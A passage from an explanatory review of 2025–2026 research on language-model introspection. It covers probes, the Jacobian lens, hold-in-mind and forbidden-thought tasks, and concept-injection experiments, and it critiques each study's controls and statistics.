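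The researchers then tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked for factual, crazy or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Then they had the models judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

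They also gave the prompts and sentences to other models to judge. The models that had written the sentences did no better than these observers, and neither group beat chance, so the reports were unreliable regardless of how the two groups compared. Comparing a model with observers is more informative when the model's score is high enough to need explaining.

The definition that takes computation into account helps with a puzzle about the condo experiments. An outsider who watches 50 of a model's choices can estimate its priorities, and Singh and colleagues note that the model has no privileged access compared with such an observer. But collecting 50 choices and fitting a regression may take more computation than asking the model, so the model's report could be less accurate and still be the best information available for that amount of computation. It is unclear whether the definition counts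 the computation used to train the observer or the model, which matters a lot when one of them has trained on thousands of examples.

### Predicting labels from hidden states

The experiments so far compare models with other models. Comparison with a much simpler observer undermined two studies of whether models can report their own activations.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, turned activations into labels that a model could learn to predict. They had a model read sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. They then measured how far this average pointed along a chosen direction in the network:

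score = a · w

Here a is the average activation vector and w is the direction. Sentences with high scores were labelled 1, and those with low scores 0. The model was given a series of labelled sentences and had to label a new one. Since the label summarizes the network's activity while it processed the sentence, this is close to a test of held content.

Some directions came from a classifier that separated moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most, whatever they meant. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction. Among the principal components, it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. It fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor only a small part of its internal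 activity.

These are among the labels that Singh and colleagues predicted from the text alone. Their classifiers used only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them. For the first principal component, the classifiers matched or beat Llama's accuracy with the same number of examples. The researchers reported similar results for other components and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

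Any reader can guess that a sentence about hurting a baby will score as immoral, so the researchers used a different control for the moral direction. They shuffled the moral and immoral labels at random before fitting the direction. This still produced a definite direction in the network, and each new sentence had a score along it, but the score no longer corresponded to an obvious meaning. A model that could read any of its activations should have been able to learn the new labels, but the tested model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

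The shuffled test is harder in more than one way, though. With fewer sentences than dimensions, a classifier can fit random labels using accidental details, and the direction it finds may matter little to how the network normally works. Singh and colleagues reran the test with enough sentences on a Qwen model that could handle a longer prompt, and accuracy was again low. The model may still have access to some meaningful directions but not to arbitrary ones. The test can't rule this out, because shuffling the labels removes their meaning along with the clues in the text.

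### Predicting which belief is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a more specific kind of held content. For example, they told a model that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, then asked it for the capital. Both Paris and New York might be active inside the network while it reasoned.

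To measure the strength of each, they copied the activations from every layer and every step of the model's reasoning into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe something. If the resulting description mentioned Paris, that activation counted as a 1 for Paris, and otherwise as a 0. Belief dominance is the average:

belief dominance of Paris = activations that yield "Paris" / all activations tested

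If the reasoning is 100 tokens long and the model has 80 layers, there are 8,000 activations to test. If 4,000 of them yield "Paris", the dominance of "Paris" is 0.5.

The models then had to predict their own belief dominance. The researchers sorted the values into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to choose the group for a new question. Its predictions were often more accurate than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that it had some access to its internal states.

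Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the input embeddings of two names. In one version these were the subject and the false answer, such as France and New York, and in the other they were the true and false answers. The classifier did not see the rest of the prompt and had no sign that the two names were in conflict. On a test set with equal numbers from each group, where chance is 33%, the better of the two versions beat the model every time:

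| Model | Belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | True answer | 47% | 50% | −3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | False answer | 39% | 54% | −15 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | True answer | 45% | 53% | −8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | False answer | 41% | 50% | −9 points |

On the original test set, where the groups differed in size, the classifiers led by 3 to 9 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were detecting how common the names are. Models tend to remember facts about well-known things better, so a famous name may be harder to displace.

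The comparison was unequal because the classifiers learned from 450 examples, while the models had 30. The results show that the names alone predict the labels well enough to explain the models' scores, but not that the models reached their predictions in the same way.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer into the model's activations. The model then predicted a higher dominance for that answer and a lower one for the true answer, a change that an observer with only the prompt couldn't have predicted. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model could be basing its prediction on the two names, without checking which belief was stronger. A vector that changes its internal version of a name would then change the prediction too.

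### Making the text uninformative

A test can also be designed so that an observer who sees only the text has no evidence to use. Ferrara's test does this by altering a model's activations, and Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) tried to do it in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, which tests whether models can control their activations. In an earlier test, Ji-An and colleagues asked models to write sentences that would earn a given label. A model can do that by writing about kindness or cruelty, without using any information about its activations.

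Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe read sentiment or another property from the model's activations, and the model received a score from 0 to 100. The model had to raise the score without being told what it measured. Some sessions rewarded positive sentiment, some rewarded negative sentiment, and some gave random scores. An observer would see only the repeated sentence and a list of scores, which would not reveal the target.

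In the main sentiment test, the probe readings became more positive in all three groups, including the one with random scores. The models' own judgements of the sentence also became more positive. Without the random group, a researcher might have mistaken this drift for control. Across four models and three datasets, some differences between the groups were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

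This is good evidence that the models lacked reliable control under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about whether they could report their activations, which may be easier than changing them. The probes were only 73.1% accurate on average, so the scores were also a noisy measure of what the model should change.

### When a strong observer hides real knowledge

A model may have some access to itself even if an observer outperforms it. The observer may be better at using public clues, and models that learn from similar data may succeed and fail on the same questions.

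Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Masked by Consensus* by testing whether a model's activations show that it will answer a question correctly. They trained one probe on the model's own activations as it read the question, and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. Each probe predicted whether the first model would be right. This measures an observer margin using probes instead of spoken reports.

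On all questions together, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models agreed in being right or wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma usually succeeds where Llama does, signs that Gemma knows the answer are also a good guide to Llama's success. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the margins in AUROC, averaged over layers, against the best other model:

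| Model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | Mathematics, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On trivia, all four models had an advantage where they disagreed, and this advantage grew in the deeper layers. They had no such advantage on mathematics. A plausible reason is that each model stores a different set of facts, while equations that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the others.

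Selecting these questions may exaggerate the effect. A probe on Gemma's activations partly relies on Llama tending to succeed when Gemma does, but in the selected set one model always succeeds where the other fails. However, the same handicap should also have produced an advantage in mathematics, and it didn't. The differences on trivia are small in any case, and they concern information in the activations. The models were not asked whether they expected to be right, so the study can't show that they could report this information.

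The same masking can occur in the film reviews. Compare an observer who always names the obvious word with two models:

| | Observer | Model that guesses | Model with some access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious word mattered (70 reviews) | 70 right | 70 right | 60 right |
| Unexpected word mattered (30 reviews) | 0 right | 0 right | 10 right |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both models have a margin of zero, but the second found 10 words that the observer missed and lost the same number of points through mistakes on easy reviews. Reporting the two groups of reviews separately would show the difference.

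Choosing reviews because the observer failed on them biases the comparison, since the observer scores zero on them by definition and any lucky guess puts the model ahead. A tester can guard against this by giving the same reviews to a second observer, ideally a near twin of the model. If the twin also finds 10 of the unexpected words, the model's success is no longer evidence that it used its own internal states.

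## Telling a model what to hold in mind while it does something else

Aoki and colleagues left their models to work out which internal property would earn a high score. Telling a model what to think about is simpler. In a hold-in-mind task, the experimenter asks the model to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. The copied text is the same whatever the model is thinking about, so the experimenter has to look for a representation of citrus fruits in the model's activations.

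These tests check whether telling a model to hold something in mind changes what is active inside it. A tester needs to know that before scoring a statement like "I was thinking about citrus fruits while I copied that." Most of the tests don't ask the model to report what it is attending to.

In the aquariums experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the model's activations matched the "aquariums" vector more closely when Lindsey told it to think about aquariums than when he told it not to. Even in the second case, the match stayed above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. The basic result held in every Claude model Lindsey tested, including the less capable ones.

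### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector can only detect a concept that the experimenter has chosen in advance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a more open-ended tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. They build a separate lens for each layer:

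1. Run the model on a text and consider a tiny change to the residual stream at one position in that layer.
2. Calculate how this change would alter the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position and at every later one.
3. Average the results over many positions in 1,000 texts.

The average is a matrix, J:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream / change in this layer's residual stream)

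To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Multiplying by J estimates what the activation would contribute to the end of the network in an average context. The norm step rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for each token. The reading is the tokens with the highest probabilities after the softmax.

The averaging matters because the effect in a single text can be misleading. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "orange" by 3 in a recipe, by 1 in a paint catalogue and by 0.5 in a tax guide. The average, 1.5, measures a general tendency to say "orange", whereas the 3 depends partly on the recipe.

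The lens has several limits as an internal reference for attention reports. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and just show the next token in the last few. It can only list single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also misses most of what the model represents, since a few lens directions can reproduce at most 10% of the variation in activations in any layer. So a concept can be missing from the lens while the model is using it.

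Some agreement between the lens's readings and the model's reports is also built in, because the lens finds content by its effect on what the model says. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models, thinks the lens is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Nanda's comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026).

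### What appears while the model copies

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. In other layers, the lens showed words such as "imagine", "thoughts" and "focused", which describe the task instead of the fruit. In the final layers, it showed "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

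They then replaced the fruit with a calculation, 3² − 2. At the same fragment, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The model had to compute both numbers, and a person would work it out in the same order.

In a third task, the model silently counted the characters in each line of a passage as it read. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. Dehaene and Naccache point out that language models keep track of line length anyway, because it helps them predict where a line will break. The count normally appears in the lens only when the task requires it.

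Over many trials of the first two tasks, Gurnee and colleagues counted a success if the target was the top word at any layer and any position. This rule is generous, because with 25 layers and 10 tokens, for example, the target would have 250 chances to appear. But the success rate was close to zero when the prompt contained no instruction about the target, so chance explains very little. When the prompt told the model to think about the target, it appeared in the lens on a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. When the prompt told the model to ignore the target, the rate was much lower but still above zero.

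When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to count silently, between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the lens were correct, depending on the wording of the instruction. Some wordings asked directly for a character count, while others asked for the "column number", so misunderstanding the task may partly explain the lower figures.

### Naming the concept may be enough

The near-zero baseline leaves out an important difference. An instruction to think about citrus fruits also puts the words "citrus fruits" in the prompt, and the baseline prompt doesn't contain them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a condition that named the target without asking the model to do anything with it, and another that forbade the thought. For the concept and arithmetic tasks, the results were:

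| Instruction | Typical wording | How often the target led the lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Target not named | Almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below mention |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as mention |
| Mention | X named, with no instruction | On most trials |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Modestly more often than mention |

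If the rates were 0% with no instruction, 70% with a mention and 80% with an instruction to focus, a tester who compared only the first and last would attribute an 80-point increase to the instruction to focus, when it added only 10 points over a mention.

A hold-in-mind task can give a false pass mainly when the prompt alone could explain both the lens reading and the model's answer. Suppose the experimenter tells the model to think about citrus fruits, finds "orange" in the lens, and then asks what it was thinking about. The model answers "citrus fruits", which matches the lens. But the mention of citrus fruits in the prompt could have produced the lens reading without any effort to concentrate, and the model could have taken its answer from the prompt, just as an outside observer who saw the prompt would.

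The "ignore" condition is better evidence that models have some control over what they hold in mind. It names the target too, so naming can't explain why the rate is lower than when the target is only mentioned. Forbidding the thought did not lower the rate in this way, so the model's control depends on the wording.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the instruction adds a label without changing much else. The researchers showed the model a snippet of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They measured how strongly the lens showed "python" and how strongly a probe for real Python code responded, after removing from the probe the part that the lens detects. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the label in the lens by several standard deviations but left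 the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A tester would therefore conclude that the model had followed the instruction if they used the lens as ground truth, but not if they used the probe.

Remembering an instruction can also look like following it. A model that has to copy a sentence while thinking about bread needs to keep track of the fact that bread is relevant, and a "bread" vector may detect this even if the model isn't thinking about bread. The words "imagine" and "focused" in the citrus readings suggest that the model does represent the task as well as its content.

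### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

Naming matters less if the prompt doesn't contain what the model is told to hold in mind. The 3² − 2 task partly avoids the problem, since its prompt doesn't contain "seven". But anyone who can do the arithmetic knows what the model should be holding in mind, so a correct report would still not show privileged access.

A small experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer. In seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item from some category but not reveal it yet. The researchers checked whether the item the model eventually named already appeared in the lens output while the model read the request. It was typically at or near the top in the model trained to act as an assistant, but typically not in the base model, which had only learned to predict text.

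Here the model's final answer is a report of content it held before answering. But the researchers used only seven prompts and took the best reading from anywhere in the user's message. The model may also name the same animal whenever anyone asks for one, in which case an observer who knew this could name the animal too.

Repeating the request doesn't fully solve this. A model's activations are the same every time it reads the same text, apart from small numerical differences. If it names an elephant on one run and an otter on the next, its activations while reading the request can't explain the difference, so the item must have been at least partly undecided until the model wrote its answer. A better test would vary the request in ways that change the item in the lens, then check whether the answer changes too and whether another model could have predicted the answer.

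### Open models and their baselines

Instructions also have this effect on models other than Claude. Researchers have repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families. The models ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, and all of them represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Rewards again worked, though somewhat less well than direct instructions.

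The interpretation of the "don't think" results depends on the baseline. Ordinary text may have some similarity to any concept vector by chance, so the replication compared the readings with those for vectors of unrelated words, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope", instead of with zero. When the model was told not to think about a concept, the readings for that concept were near this baseline, though often slightly above it. The Gemma 3 readings needed a further correction because a few enormous values in the model's residual stream dominate any comparison. Subtracting the model's average activation removed most of the resulting noise.

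The "think" and "don't think" prompts both name the concept, so naming alone doesn't explain the difference between their results. In the replication, this difference was much larger than the difference between prompts that only affirmed or denied something about the concept, such as its existence. The instruction seems more effective in these results than in the lens results, possibly because a concept vector measures how strongly the concept is present, while the lens score only records whether the concept reached the top of a list.

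Researchers comparing 25 models used another way to control for the effect of naming the concept. They kept the concept's name the same and changed only the requested intensity, on a four-point scale from weak to strong. In most models, the readings rose with the requested intensity. Models could often restrict the concept to part of the sentence, most reliably the end, but none could concentrate it in a particular layer when told to. Size did not predict success, and the best score came from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the comparison.

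If a model with 270 million parameters can do this, the mechanism may be simple. The instruction might mark the upcoming sentence as relevant to the concept, so that attention heads carry information about the concept to those words. This would change what the model holds in mind, but it wouldn't require the model to monitor its own state, and a model might do it without being able to report it.

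The Jacobian lens results have less support outside Claude. Nanda and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 texts and had "moderate success" repeating the experiments with instructions. In separate tests, their lens failed to recover the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems. They think their own error or the model's weaker abilities could explain this failure. So far, the evidence for the sequence from "nine" to "seven" comes mainly from Claude.

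### Holding two things at once

People usually do worse at one demanding task when they add another. If holding a concept in mind uses some limited capacity in a model, it might also make the model worse at other tasks. That drop in performance would be a sign that the model is holding something, and researchers could measure it without reading the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude two hidden tasks while it copied a sentence. In one version it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, and in the other on citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. At tokens where one task's content was among the top 10 words in the lens, they measured how often the other task's content was also in the top 10. For comparison, they measured how often the other task's content appeared at the same tokens when a different prompt gave the model only that task.

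| Hidden tasks | Both at the same token | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as they would if neither affected the other, but a concept and a computed answer rarely did. In the example with 3² − 2, citrus words appeared at "ook", inside "crookedly", and the answer appeared at "on", the next word.

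The answer to the calculation also appeared less often overall. It reached the lens's top five words somewhere in the sentence on 95% of trials when the calculation was the only hidden task, and on 72% when the model also had a concept to hold. Dehaene and Naccache call this a moderate decline in the model's performance, but the model never wrote down an answer, so the figures don't show how often it got the sum right. It may have computed "seven" just as often but represented it less strongly, or in a form that the lens doesn't read.

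Measuring interference in behaviour requires a task with a visible answer, so the comparison of 25 models also used algebra problems of increasing difficulty in place of copying. The concept remained active while the models worked, but their answers were about as accurate as when they weren't told to think about it. The interference seen in the lens therefore did not clearly show up in the models' written work.

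Even if accuracy had fallen, the extra words in the prompt might have been responsible. Emura and Sugawara (2026) controlled for this in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and asked a question about the sentence. The model had to solve the sums in one condition and ignore them in another. They wanted to know whether models under load would fall back on common sense and misread implausible sentences, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender."

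GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences more often when solving the sums than when ignoring them, which suggests that the second task itself caused errors. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally did no worse when solving the sums than when ignoring them, though both conditions were harder than reading the plain sentence. For these four models, the extra text alone could explain the errors. The study didn't ask any model to hold a concept in mind, but a test that does needs the same control. If accuracy falls when a model is told to think about citrus fruits, the tester should check whether it falls as much when the prompt mentions them but calls them irrelevant.

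### Forbidding a thought

A model's writing might also reveal what it is holding in mind. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) named *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* after a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added an instruction to include white bears, not to mention them, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. They tested 17 kinds of concept, including knives, passwords and self-harm.

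Probes detected a concept in the model's activations far better when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it. At layer 4, their average score at the words naming the concept was 0.883 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.873 when it requested it and 0.073 when it did neither. But much of this difference may just reflect the words in the prompt. At layer 0, the scores for forbidding and requesting were both 0.802. The model has 32 layers and the results cover 33, so layer 0 is presumably the vectors for the words before any processing, where a probe would find "white bear" only because the instruction contains the phrase.

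To address this, Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade concepts by description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still gave raised scores, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact name. But a description still mentions the concept, so this test can't separate the effect of forbidding it from the effect of bringing it up. In most layers, forbidding a concept produced slightly lower scores than requesting it. The study therefore found that a forbidden concept persists, but didn't find the strengthening that the white bear story would suggest.

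They then measured how similar the model's writing was in meaning to the forbidden concept:

| Instruction | Mean similarity | Texts that named the concept | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| Don't mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Don't mention something else | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

In matched pairs, forbidding the concept raised similarity by 0.012 compared with no instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as the concept leaking into the text. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

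The last row of the table weakens that interpretation. In matched pairs, forbidding flowers left the text 0.0115 closer to white bears than forbidding white bears did. Some of the drift may therefore come from adding a prohibition, whatever it forbids.

This second comparison isn't fair either. The researchers excluded texts that named the forbidden concept, which probably explains why that row has only 375 texts and why 0% of them named it. They did not exclude such texts from the control condition. If texts that name the concept score only 0.1 higher than the others, the 12.3% in the control would raise its average by about 0.012, which is enough to account for the difference. Drift is weak evidence of held content until someone repeats the comparison with these texts removed from every condition.

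One of the study's attention figures needs correcting. These figures measure attention weights, not held content. The text gives the words naming the concept an average weight of 0.001 when the concept was forbidden and 0.012 when it was requested, but reports the difference as −0.002 instead of −0.011. The detailed results give 0.01189 for requests and a difference of −0.00194, which implies an average of 0.00995 for prohibitions, so the 0.001 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.010. Forbidding the concept lowered attention to those words by about 16%, not by more than 90% as the text's averages imply.

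Some individual heads showed the opposite effect. One in layer 14 gave the concept's name 0.068 more weight when the prompt forbade it. The increase was 0.053 compared with forbidding something unrelated (p = 0.0057), but this comparison used only seven pairs, and about six of the 1,024 heads would reach that p-value by chance. The average difference across heads in this comparison was not significant.

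Ramnauth and Scassellati couldn't tell whether the persisting concept helps the model obey or merely accompanies the instruction. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that it helps. They gave Claude sentences that implied a concept, such as a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Then they removed the lens direction for "France" from the earlier layers among those where the lens gives readable results. Claude could still name France when asked for the country described, but when asked for a different one, it named France about five times as often as it did without the removal. Removing the direction for another country had a smaller effect.

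A model may need to represent a concept to avoid it, which makes reports about forbidden thoughts hard to score. If a model represents France so that it can avoid saying the word, "I'm not thinking about France" is false as a claim about what it represents, even if it never says "France". But "I'm making sure not to say France" could be true. A tester who treats any trace of France as proof of disobedience would wrongly fail the second report.

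### When the question changes the answer

In all of these tasks, the prompt, including the request for a report, affects the state that the tester wants to measure.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude either for the next word of a passage or for some property of the text, then showed it the same passage in both cases. In one passage the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude correctly answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared in the lens at three positions.

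The same thing happened with tense, dialect, formality, grammatical number and tone. For instance, Claude continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", so it was using the dialect whether or not the label appeared in the lens. The question determined whether the model represented the property in a form it could easily name.

Suppose a tester asks, "Are you paying attention to the tense of this passage?" and then presents the text. The model answers yes, and the lens shows "past". The report is true, but it might not have been if the tester hadn't asked. The question may also prime the answer more directly, since "part of speech" is associated with "adjective". A useful control would check whether wrong labels, such as "noun" for an adjective, also become more common in the lens after the question. If they do, part of the effect comes from naming the category.

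Asking afterwards avoids some of this. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so a question at the end doesn't change the activations from the passage. But the model writes its answer from new positions after the question, where it can draw on those earlier activations or answer from whatever state the question has produced.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied this kind of report in conversations. They asked models to rate their wellbeing, interest, impulsivity and focus from 0 to 9. The focus rating is only loosely a claim about held content, because the model rates how focused it is, not what it is focused on. As a reference for each state, they trained a probe on contrasting examples. Another model played the user in 40 ten-turn conversations. At each turn, the researchers asked for a rating in a separate copy of the conversation,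 so the tested model never saw its earlier ratings.

When the models simply gave their most likely digit, they repeated one or a few numbers whatever the probe showed. Martorell and Bianchi therefore averaged over all the digits the model might have given:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

A model might assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8 in one conversation, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 in another. It would answer 7 both times, but the expected ratings would be 6.9 and 6.7. Scoring only the written digits would miss this difference, and could fail a model that should pass.

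In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the expected ratings tended to rise and fall with the probe readings, a link that explained 12% to 54% of the variation, depending on the state. For some states the link was stronger in larger Llama models, explaining nearly 93% of the variation at 8 billion parameters. The results held only partly in other model families. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also shifted the ratings as predicted.

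Martorell and Bianchi took the probe readings before they asked for the rating. The order matters because the request could itself change the state, much as the questions about tense and dialect changed what the lens showed. A link between the ratings and those earlier readings suggests that the ratings carry some information about the state before the question. It doesn't show that the model got this information by introspection, because someone else reading the conversation might have guessed similar ratings.

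Ratings can still be useful if the question shifts the model's state. If the shift is the same in every conversation, the ratings can track the state before the question as well as they track the state after it. They become misleading if the question shifts the state more in some conversations than in others and changes how the conversations rank.

The experimenter can detect this problem by reading the probe both before and after the question and comparing the ratings with each reading. If the question is how focused the model was while writing its last answer, a rating that matches only the later reading may be grounded, but it doesn't describe the state the question was about.

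## Planting a thought and asking the model to name it

A model told to think about citrus fruits can report them later just by rereading its prompt. To avoid this, experimenters use concept injection. They add a concept vector, such as the one for "bread", directly to the model's activations without mentioning bread in the text. They then ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought and what the thought is about. An observer who saw only the text could do no better than guess. These tests address held content, and the ground truth is the vector the experimenter added.

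### How the experiment works

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to neurosurgery. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised it for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and most later studies copy its main steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply begins. Subtract the average recording for many other words. The result is the concept vector.
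2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector while the model reads this question and writes its answer. On sham trials, add nothing.
4. Repeat this with different layers and strengths.
5. Score separately whether the model claims to notice a thought (detection) and whether it names the right concept (naming).

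In step 3, the residual stream h at each position becomes

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength. If α is too small, the model notices nothing, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish.

Detection and naming need separate scores because a model can fail at one and not the other. Suppose a model says yes on 40 of 100 injection trials and names the right concept on 10 of them. If it also says yes on 40 of 100 sham trials, its yes answers are not evidence that it detected the injections. But the 10 correct names still need an explanation, because the model had thousands of words to choose from.

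### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey counted a response as a success only if the model said that it noticed a thought, named the right concept, announced the thought before writing the concept's name, and wrote coherently. Another Claude model scored the responses. The rule about order excludes cases in which a model learns of the injection from its own writing. In one such case, Claude said it detected nothing, began to describe its state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then changed its answer.

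The experiment directly tests three of Lindsey's four conditions for introspective awareness. Correct naming tests accuracy, the difference between injection and sham trials tests grounding, and the required order tests internality. The experiment doesn't directly test the fourth condition, metacognitive representation.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released Claude models claimed to notice a thought in 100 sham trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the models said yes in 20% of injection trials, a yes would be correct at least 87% of the time, even with a 3% false-alarm rate. A no would be weak evidence that nothing was injected, since there would still be a 44% chance that Lindsey had injected something.

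The share of yes answers may be higher than 20%, because a trial counted as a success only if the model also named the concept correctly. Lindsey picked the layer and strength that worked best, so the success rate on new concepts might be a little lower.

Claude failed to name the injected concept in most trials. At low strengths, it usually said it noticed nothing. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial, as when an "ocean" injection led Claude to add that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated its response. With "vegetables" injected, for example, Claude wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

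Training after the initial text prediction also affected the results. The base models did no better on injection trials than expected from their false alarm rate, and some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to notice thoughts on sham trials.

Claude could also detect some vectors with no clear meaning. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors, and even then Claude noticed only 9 in 100. It detected concept vectors with their signs reversed about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength. In both cases, the words Claude named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. So a model can correctly report that a vector is present but make up the concept it names.

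The explanation in step 2 matters too. When Lindsey left it out and just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses hinted at the injected concept.

### Swapping one thought for another

Lindsey's experiment doesn't show which part of a concept vector produces the report. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the lens showed that word. When they reran the model and swapped its activations along the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", changing nothing else, Claude answered "Rugby".

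They repeated such swaps across 14 categories, using only targets that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. To find out which part of a concept vector matters, they made vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a lens part, which was the best combination of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

| What they swapped | Target among the model's five likeliest answers |
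|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the lens directions. When the researchers held the lens readings for the relevant words at their normal values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

In these figures, a swap counted as successful if the target reached the top five, even if the model said something else. The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so this scaling made it roughly four times larger relative to the remainder than normal. Because the lens directions have some influence on reports built in, the more informative result is that the remainder has so little effect, although it makes up most of the model's representation of the concept. A probe that reads the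 remainder could therefore detect "rugby" in a model that has no way to report it.

They also adapted Lindsey's question about injected thoughts, but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected one. Without an injection, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading "If so" in the question. When they injected the lens direction for "lightning" into the user's message, Claude named lightning, and this worked for most of the concepts they tried. Because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the experiment tests whether Claude can name an injected concept but not whether it can detect the injection.

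### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

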